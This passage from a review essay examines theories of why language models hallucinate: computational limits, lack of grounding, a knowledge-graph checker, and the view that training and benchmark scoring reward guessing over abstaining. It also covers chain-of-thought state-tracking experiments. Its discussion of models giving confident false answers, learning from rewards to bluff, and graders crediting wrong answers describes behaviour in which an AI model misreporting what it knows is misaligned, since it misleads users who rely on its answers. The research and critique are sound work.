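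The general principle is sound, but matrix multiplication, one of the paper's main examples, doesn't fit it. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes n³ multiplications. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by the paper's own formula the model performs at least 4n⁴d operations. With n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications and the model performs at least 400 million × d operations. The model could still get the product wrong, but the amount of computation available is no reason to expect it to.

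Another example is listing every string of k tokens that can be made from n different tokens. The number of strings, nᵏ, soon exceeds N²d as k grows. But the model makes a new pass through the network for every token it writes, so it also does more computation for a longer list. Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra tokens written by reasoning models remove the limit, partly because complex tasks may need far more tokens than a model can write.

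Their argument works better for checking that a route through n cities is the shortest possible. Comparing it with every alternative means examining (n − 1)!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. This assumes brute force, and a better method can be much faster. As Xu and colleagues point out, one way of computing Fibonacci numbers takes exponential time and another takes linear time.

Sikka and Sikka infer that one model can't, in general, verify another's work on such tasks. But a model that can't check a route can still say so, which takes very little computation. The limit on computation therefore explains why a model may be unable to give a correct answer, but not why it gives a false one.

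### A model with no contact with the world

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the argument from grounding in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They call the transformer a "coherence engine". Training rewards it for producing text that resembles human writing, whether or not the text is true. The model has to add another token at every step, so they say it has no option to suspend or abstain.

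Ackermann and Emanuilov also argue that words have a different kind of meaning for a model than for a person. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they hold that people understand things by living among them, with a sense of time, moods and concerns. In a transformer, tokens are related only to other tokens. They call the resulting semantic space "flat" because nothing in it rules out a continuation that is impossible in the real world.

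Their example is a prompt that says Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born, but a model may still write a fluent explanation because all these words commonly appear together. The same model often gives the correct dates if someone asks when each man lived.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) uses this account to dispute OpenAI's view that models fabricate because scoring rewards guessing. The paper argues that when a model gives every possible next token a low probability, this shows only that similar text was rare in training, not that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. Rare and missing facts produce the same weak signal, so the model can't distinguish them. Rewards can therefore make it abstain more often, but not specifically when it lacks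 the answer, and only an outside checker can prevent false answers. If this is right, fabrication is inevitable for a transformer without one.

A model can always continue the text without saying something false, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave this kind of answer to about half of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain, but they describe this as repeating a pattern of words in contexts like those where it learned the pattern. The disagreement is then about whether the model can abstain at the right times. That depends on whether its internal states differ between questions it can and can't answer, which researchers can measure.

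Lack of contact with the world is also less of an obstacle than claimed. Text contains much information about the world, including when Aristotle and Galileo lived. A person who knows both men only from books can tell that neither taught the other. The model in the example also has the dates but fails to use them. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that current frontier models are less likely to make this mistake, and credit reinforcement learning and retrieval with filtering out obvious errors. They add that the underlying architecture hasn't changed and that similar errors will appear elsewhere. But if reinforcement learning can stop a model from making an error, the architecture doesn't make that error inevitable.

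The argument is not specific to transformers. A recurrent network trained on the same text would have no more contact with the world than a transformer does, and it would also have to produce one token at a time.

### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, tested an outside checker. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Colorado River, traverses, Colorado". Their graph held 118,047 of these triples about rivers in the United States, mainly from DBpedia, which extracts structured data from Wikipedia. The system answers a question in five steps:

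1. It retrieves the relevant part of the graph and gives it to a language model.
2. The model writes an answer.
3. Another program extracts the factual claims from the answer as triples.
4. The Oracle looks up each triple in the graph and tests it against seven rules, one of which is that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
5. If any claim fails, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise it outputs the answer.

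They compared this system with models working alone, models with further training, and a model that retrieved relevant passages but had no checker.

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B trained on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B trained to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
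| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the Oracle let through no false answers and that all its abstentions were appropriate. They found the same on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced each other, where the system got 89.0% right.

Retrieval alone had already raised accuracy to this level. The Oracle turned the remaining wrong answers into abstentions. Its perfect scores follow almost directly from how they are defined, because it abstains when a claim isn't in the graph, which is also when an abstention counts as appropriate. The evaluation also assumes that the system extracts every claim correctly. The rules caught only half of the claims that broke them.

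The Oracle guarantees only that answers agree with the graph, and a language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes. The Oracle will approve any error that the graph contains. It will also block any true claim that the graph lacks, which is the trade-off between accuracy and coverage that Imamura describes.

These results show that checking answers against a good record works. Xu and colleagues also regard outside knowledge as a possible remedy, because their theorem for individual models assumes that a model learns about f only from examples. But a checker's success doesn't show that training must fail. The direct evidence for that claim comes from a single run of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. After training on all the river questions, it got only 8.5% of them right, about half its original score. This suggests that the training went wrong, and Ackermann and Emanuilov say that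 different settings might have reduced the loss.

When they trained the model to abstain, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, which they call barely better than chance. They take chance to be 50%, but if a model abstained at random, its rate of appropriate abstentions would match the share of questions that called for abstention, which they don't report.

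## The view that training and scoring teach models to guess

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang trace fabrication to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a model that learns to match the statistics of its training text will produce some false statements, even if the text contains none. Later, tests that give no credit for declining to answer lead developers to favour models that guess. They published this theory as an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. In the *Nature* version, they attribute hallucination to training objectives and evaluation incentives rather than to an inherent deficiency of language models.

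Unlike the diagonalisation proofs, this theory estimates how often a model will be wrong.

### Judging a statement and generating one

In the mathematical part of their theory, Kalai and colleagues compare generating a text with judging whether a text is valid, a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid (IIV). They prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities are a poor guide to validity must also generate many errors.

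Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements about people's birthdays. The valid texts form the set V and the texts that contain an error form the set E, with |V| and |E| standing for the number of texts in each. Training text follows a distribution p that gives every text in E a probability of zero, so the training data contain no errors. The trained model has its own distribution p̂ over the same texts. Its generative error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors:

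err = p̂(E)

Half of the examples in the IIV test come from p and are therefore valid. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely. A language model doesn't label texts as valid or invalid, so Kalai and colleagues classify a text x as valid if the model's probability for it, p̂(x), is greater than 1/|E|, and as invalid otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that this classification is wrong on an example from the test.

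One more quantity measures calibration. If T is the set of accepted texts, then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

is the gap between how often the model generates texts from T and how often they occur in the training distribution. Theorem 1 holds for any model and any error-free training distribution:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The verdict can be wrong in two ways. The first is to accept a false text. Such a text appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, because any text at or below that threshold is rejected. Each accepted false text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

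The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Let B be the set of all rejected texts. Everything in B that occurs in the training distribution is valid, and half of the test comes from that distribution, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to err_iiv and p(B) to the theorem's 2 err_iiv. The model generates texts from B with a probability that differs from p(B) by δ. It generates valid texts from B with a probability of at most |V|/|E|, because B contains at most |V| valid texts and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. It therefore generates false texts from B with a probability of at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

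For a single unknown birthday, for example, there are 365 possible statements, one true and 364 false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the verdict is to reject them all. That is right for the false dates and wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is accepted, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

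A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, because that answer counts as valid. If the training text always gives a date, the theorem still holds, because the model's only answer never occurs in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The argument therefore depends heavily on the calibration term, since a model can avoid the bound by not matching its training text.

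Pretraining works against this escape. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text and is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all the texts in T by the same factor, then rescaling every probability so that they still add up to 1. They show that δ is the steepness of the loss as this factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This argument requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, but the model needn't know much, since one that gives every text in X the same probability also has a δ of zero.

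The bound applies to any architecture and doesn't depend on next-token prediction. OpenAI's preprint points out that people also produce one word at a time, and argues that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 doesn't determine the misclassification rate. The rate should be low for spelling, which has patterns that a model can learn. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a figure for the rate from the training data. They extend a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which applies to models that generate text without a prompt and never abstain.

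Both results use a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Suppose a small training set mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will be of someone new is 20%.

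Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. If N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. "About" depends on the size of the data. For birthdays, m is 364 and the second term is about half a percentage point. With a billion examples the third term is also about half a point, so the guaranteed error rate is 19% if δ is zero. With a million examples the third term is almost 12 points, and the guarantee drops to less than 8%.

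The proof starts from the fact that a trained model can't depend on the answer to a question that never appeared in training. That answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. Whichever answers the model's probabilities classify as right or wrong, those classifications will be wrong half the time on average. Doubling this error rate, as in Theorem 1, gives the whole share of unseen questions.

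The number of facts that appeared once matters because it indicates how many facts the training data left out. A model may remember every fact that appeared once and make its errors on others. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it sees and, for unseen questions, either abstains or guesses evenly among the possible answers. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate. The bound is therefore nearly the best possible, since a calibrated model need not do much worse than it.

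Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. Singletons exclude abstentions, so the bound already allows for a corpus with many abstentions. A calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, and obituaries rarely contain abstentions about birth dates because their writers usually know when the person was born.

The bound also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when this is false, for example, if users ask mostly about obscure people.

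Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship using data they could control. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. The final figure is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

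They then fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples to disturb the models' calibration. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors but doesn't guarantee that it will.

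Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely confirming their account. But the published version of Miao and Kearns's paper lists Kalai and Vempala, by their initials and institutions, as its reviewers, so the support is not fully independent. Miao and Kearns also say they used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly.

Giving up calibration may not be enough to stop the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the 2023 setting and define a model's innovation as the probability that it generates a statement that is not in its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these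 assumptions, any new statement the model generates is almost certainly false.

The second assumption fits birthdays but not reasoning, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. The result also doesn't rule out the remedy that matters most in practice, which is for the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, since it then need not say anything new.

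### Errors the singleton rate doesn't explain

Training data mention most country capitals many times, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory suggests. Books and articles also appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases.

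Kalai and colleagues have another category, the poor model, for errors like these. Let G be the set of all verdict rules that a family of models, such as all transformers of a certain size, can produce when the weights and the threshold vary. Let opt(G) be the lowest misclassification rate of any rule in G. Theorem 1 still holds with opt(G) in place of err_iiv. So if no model in the family can represent a concept well, every calibrated model in the family will make errors on it.

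Their example of such a family is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. The model must predict "her" in "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "his" in "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", but the two preceding words are "out of" in both. It will therefore be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from, and the architecture is entirely to blame.

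OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, though the word has only one. The model receives the word as four tokens: D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, the preprint concludes that R1 is the better model for this task.

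Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow from rules, such as those of arithmetic, and they suggest that other architectures or learning methods might reduce such errors. The theory is thus compatible with the argument from fixed depth, because a transformer with too few layers for some long procedure would be one kind of poor model.

This flexibility limits what the theory can explain. It provides a quantitative explanation that others can test when a model gets a rare fact wrong, but for errors about common facts it implies only that the model is poor in some respect. Researchers then have to find out separately whether the architecture, the training method or the size of the network is at fault.

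The lower bounds also apply only to models that haven't been post-trained. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that could never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system isn't calibrated, and post-training can likewise move a language model away from calibration. In a talk in December 2025, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. The theory must therefore also explain why models still hallucinate after post-training.

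### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's guess has probability q of being right, its expected score is q for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one of a finite number of plausible answers must have some chance of being correct.

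A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will therefore beat one that always abstains, although about 997 of its dates will be wrong. Adding a search engine reduces how often the model has to guess, but guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of a guess is

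q − (1 − q) × L

which is above zero only if q > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric.

The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA shows how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues ran their own comparison on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions for the *Nature* paper.

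| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 21% | 43% |
| Score if each error costs one point | −56.2 | −4.8 |

The o4-mini model answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also made almost four times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each error puts GPT-5-mini ahead, although both models then score below 0, which is what a program that never answered would get. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy doesn't seem to come from having learned fewer facts, since it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty.

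Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of scoring is by looking at four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, and the ten tests used in them. The tests cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, logic puzzles, following instructions, repairing software, and very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

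The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly made-up answer. Language models also grade some of the other tests, and they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

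Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose the leaderboards themselves. They acknowledge that one of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests accept "I don't know". One such test describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but a model that answers every question wrongly can still have perfect calibration on this measure if it states 0% confidence each time.

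### Whether test scores steer training

The theory also depends on developers responding to test scores, because a test that rewards guessing doesn't change a model by itself. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for these scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Their paper doesn't include a test of this claim or data on how any company selects its models.

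Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same tests when they release a model. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that tests designed to measure hallucination had not become widely used. Both facts show what developers pay attention to in public, but they are only indirect evidence of what shaped the models.

The comparison of the two OpenAI models is evidence against this view. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored below its predecessor on accuracy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Developers can accept a lower accuracy score, or publish a different score, when they care about errors. The incentive to reward guessing is probably real, but it competes with others, such as keeping users' trust.

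One might also object that three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, so they were judging a practice their own employer took part in. They attribute much of the problem to leaderboards that the whole field shares, although OpenAI and its competitors each decide what to reward in training. Their main example also makes a newer OpenAI product look better than an older one. However, anyone can check the proofs and how the ten tests award marks, and the example shows an OpenAI model giving wrong answers to more than three-quarters of the questions. The objection is strongest against the claim about what drives development, because readers have only the researchers' word for it.

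Scoring can also affect a model more directly, through reinforcement learning, where each answer receives a reward and training adjusts the network to increase that reward. If a correct final answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, the argument about guessing applies to the training itself, whether or not developers look at leaderboards. Researchers can test this version of the theory, which predicts that such training makes models abstain less.

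### What post-training does to abstention

Like reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a model on example answers during post-training could teach it to make things up, because some examples contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. A model trained on such an example might learn the fact, but it might also learn to give specific answers when it lacks the knowledge to support them.

According to OpenAI's preprint, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues for the finding that unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning cause more hallucination. Later experiments by Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition matters as well as novelty. They used only invented biographies, which were all new to the models. When more of the biographies appeared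 several times in the training set, the models learned them faster and generated fewer falsehoods.

Training on human ratings would also reward guessing if people prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. WildBench's scale shows how a grader could build in such a preference. But OpenAI's preprint cites evidence that training on human preferences reduces some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These results don't settle whether it encourages guessing about obscure facts.

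The evidence on reasoning training is more direct. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information. For example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for it. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science questions and deleted the information needed to solve them.

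The researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. They also counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing information. Making models larger hardly helped. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) abstained when they should have at almost the same average rate.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were made from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects such models are trained on most. Letting them write more before answering made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but generally made their abstention worse. They often invented information missing from the question, and gave a definite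 answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning.

That comparison covers only two pairs of models. One of the reasoning models, a version of Llama, was trained to reason by imitating text from the larger DeepSeek-R1, so its decline may come from the kind of text it imitated rather than from a reward for correct answers. A language model was used to label which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human judgements 88% of the time.

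Another of their experiments is closer to the prediction. The Tülu 3 project released copies of its model after each stage of post-training, which used example answers, then preferences, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. Post-training as a whole made the model abstain more often when it should, except on questions with missing context, but the reinforcement learning stage by itself reduced abstention. The reduction is what one would expect if rewards for correct answers teach guessing, and the overall increase suggests that the earlier stages can teach a model to abstain.

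Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied this kind of training with mathematics problems that are ambiguous or lack necessary information. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the rate at which models declined to answer such problems by more than 80% in some cases. Mixing in one unanswerable problem for every nine ordinary ones reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The network was the same in both cases, but only the mixed training rewarded it for declining, which is strong evidence that the drop came from the training.

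The models may still be able to notice a flawed question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can tell internally, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. This fits the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in the written reasoning. It also fits the idea that models have learned that only definite answers earn a reward.

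These experiments used unanswerable questions and models from 2025 or earlier. Questions about obscure facts are different because they have answers, which the model lacks. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked four reasoning models questions of this kind, from SimpleQA, without saying how they would score the answers. The shares below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

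| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but almost never abstained on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half of the questions it did not get right, and had the lowest accuracy of the four models. The comparison used each model's default settings, so it isn't a controlled test of their training. But all four are reasoning models, and their abstention rates differ far too much for reasoning training alone to determine how often a model guesses.

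## Whether writing out the steps removes the limit

The proofs about fixed depth don't apply to a model that writes out its steps and reads them back. In theory, this is enough to overcome the limit on problems like the shell game, but some current models succeed over a thousand swaps and others fail completely.

### The shell game with every arrangement written down

Suppose a model follows the same eight swaps as before and writes down the arrangement after each one. Its text begins like this:

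start: A B C D E
swap 1 and 3: C B A D E
swap 3 and 5: C B E D A

To write a line, the model has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, copy three letters, and exchange the other two. This takes the same few layers for the eight-hundredth swap as for the eighth. The model can ignore the older arrangements because the latest one contains everything it needs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe writing out the steps as resetting the depth. When the model writes down a result it has computed partway through the network, that result goes back into the first layer. This works only if the tokens contain the result. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the working would have been, and did no better than when it answered immediately.

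Writing out the steps makes the output longer. A network could follow a thousand swaps in ten rounds by repeatedly combining them in pairs, but writing out the arrangement after each swap takes a thousand lines.

### How much a model has to write

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Their main result compares it with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If t(n) is the number of steps allowed for an input of length n, then

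TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The left side is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and the right side is the set a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. In the proof, each token stands for one step of the machine. The transformer needs the machine's current position on the tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, explains that the transformer can reconstruct this position by adding up all the earlier movements.

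| Tokens written before answering | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | No known problem that it couldn't solve without them |
| About n | Every regular language, including the S5 problem |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. The shell game fits this description because five objects have only 120 arrangements. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the time an ordinary computer needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A transformer with no limit on how much it writes can simulate any Turing machine.

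A very short chain of thought adds little because it has so few possible versions. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 make only 1,024 different texts. A circuit could check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. This takes many more gates but hardly any more depth. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a transformer that writes about log n tokens stays in the same circuit class as one that writes none.

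The proofs depend on simplifications. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention, in which a head gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, and slightly change how the network rescales its hidden states. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

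Li and colleagues also tested whether training could find such a solution. They trained small transformers on the S5 problem. Those that answered directly mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Transformers that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the problem even with few layers.

Models that wrote out the steps did better because they could read them back, rather than because the steps gave them more to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training another group of models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back, and these models didn't learn the task well either. But Li and colleagues trained separate models for each sequence length, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can keep using the method on longer sequences than it has seen.

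### StateBench and its four tiers

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal tested a wider range of models in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Their benchmark, StateBench, has four tiers of difficulty. Each model is given a list of up to 64,000 changes to between 2 and 16 variables and has to report the final values.

| Tier | What the changes do | Example |
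|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a constant that nothing later can alter | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | Replace an old value with a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Soluble | Change a variable by an amount that adds to its current value | x = x + 3 |
| General finite | Exchange the values of two variables | x and y swap |

The same problem can appear as computer code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, or three other kinds of text.

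Petty and colleagues first trained small models on the benchmark itself, without written steps. At the lengths used in training, up to 256 changes, the transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers but did not fully learn the general tier. They then tested Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, without training it on the task. It did well on constants, got about 90% right on the aperiodic tier and scored at chance on the general tier.

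They also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final values instead of choosing from five options. Petty and colleagues call these reasoning models but do not report the models' reasoning settings or how much the models could write. All four did well on the first two tiers. On the soluble and general tiers, their accuracy fell to chance as the prompts grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Petty and colleagues conclude that none of the pretrained models they tested solves even the soluble tier robustly.

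The S5 theorem can't explain failures on that tier. To find the final value of x, a model can find the last fixed value x received and add the later increases to it in any order. Petty and colleagues prove that an idealised transformer can solve every problem of this kind in a single pass if its numerical precision grows slowly with the input. With more limited precision, a transformer can't solve some problems at every length, even aperiodic ones, so the architecture may still contribute to these errors when a model answers directly. A model that writes down each new value doesn't have to solve the whole problem in a single pass.

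Some of the failures may have happened because the models ran out of room to write. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tested models on new StateBench problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply. The prompts had about 32,000 tokens for Opus and Sol and about 16,000 for Luna. Lee repeated the GPT-6 tests with four times the token limit and high reasoning effort, and also let every model write and run a program. Each row below covers 30 problems.

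| Model and tier | Correct | Reached the limit | Correct with more room and effort | Correct with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, soluble | 17 | 13 | not tested | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, general | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, soluble | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, general | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, soluble | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, general | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

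Opus correctly answered every solvable problem it finished, so its score of 17 reflects the limit on its output and is little evidence of how well it keeps track of steps. The GPT-6 models finished most of their answers but got nearly all of them wrong, and giving them more room to write barely helped. Both could usually write a program that solved the problem, so they seem to have understood the task but failed to carry out the steps themselves.

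### A thousand room swaps

Lee also wrote a version of the S5 problem in ordinary language. Each document is in Korean and describes five people in five rooms, followed by up to 1,000 swaps between pairs of people. The model has to say where everyone ends up, and its answer counts as correct only if all five rooms are right. The models could reason but not run code.

Of the ten models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five 1,000-swap documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four. Grok 4.7 solved one, and GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra solved none. A score of one means very little here, because in one document everyone ended up back where they started, so "nobody moved" was the right answer. Nemotron reached its output limit on every long document without giving an answer.

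The successful models used many reasoning tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically used 3,092 for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at each length. In theory, this kind of linear growth is enough. GPT-6.1 Sol used 15,534 tokens for 1,000 swaps.

Five documents are too few for a precise estimate. A model that solved only 55% of such documents would still solve all five about one time in twenty. But these results rule out the claim that transformer-based assistants can never follow a long S5 problem by reasoning.

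Lee's proposed remedy, the exact-state layer, has the model read each change while a separate program applies the changes in order. Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron all went from zero to five correct documents this way, so they could evidently read the individual swaps but had difficulty combining them. Lee, who developed the layer and works for the company Attractor Dynamics, also reports that a simple text-matching program could read these documents perfectly without any language model.

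In a further test, Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B a series of rearrangements of five items and asked for the final arrangement. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 problems right when there were only two rearrangements to combine. With reasoning, it got 96 right, and it made no errors with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements. Combining two rearrangements takes far fewer steps than a network of this size has layers, so the failure without reasoning is not evidence of the TC0 limit.

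However, reasoning failed more often on longer problems. Qwen3.8-27B wrote every arrangement correctly in 23 of 25 problems with 64 rearrangements, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256. None of these runs reached the output limit.

### Whether small errors must add up

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a general argument for expecting this decline in slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text away from any correct answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

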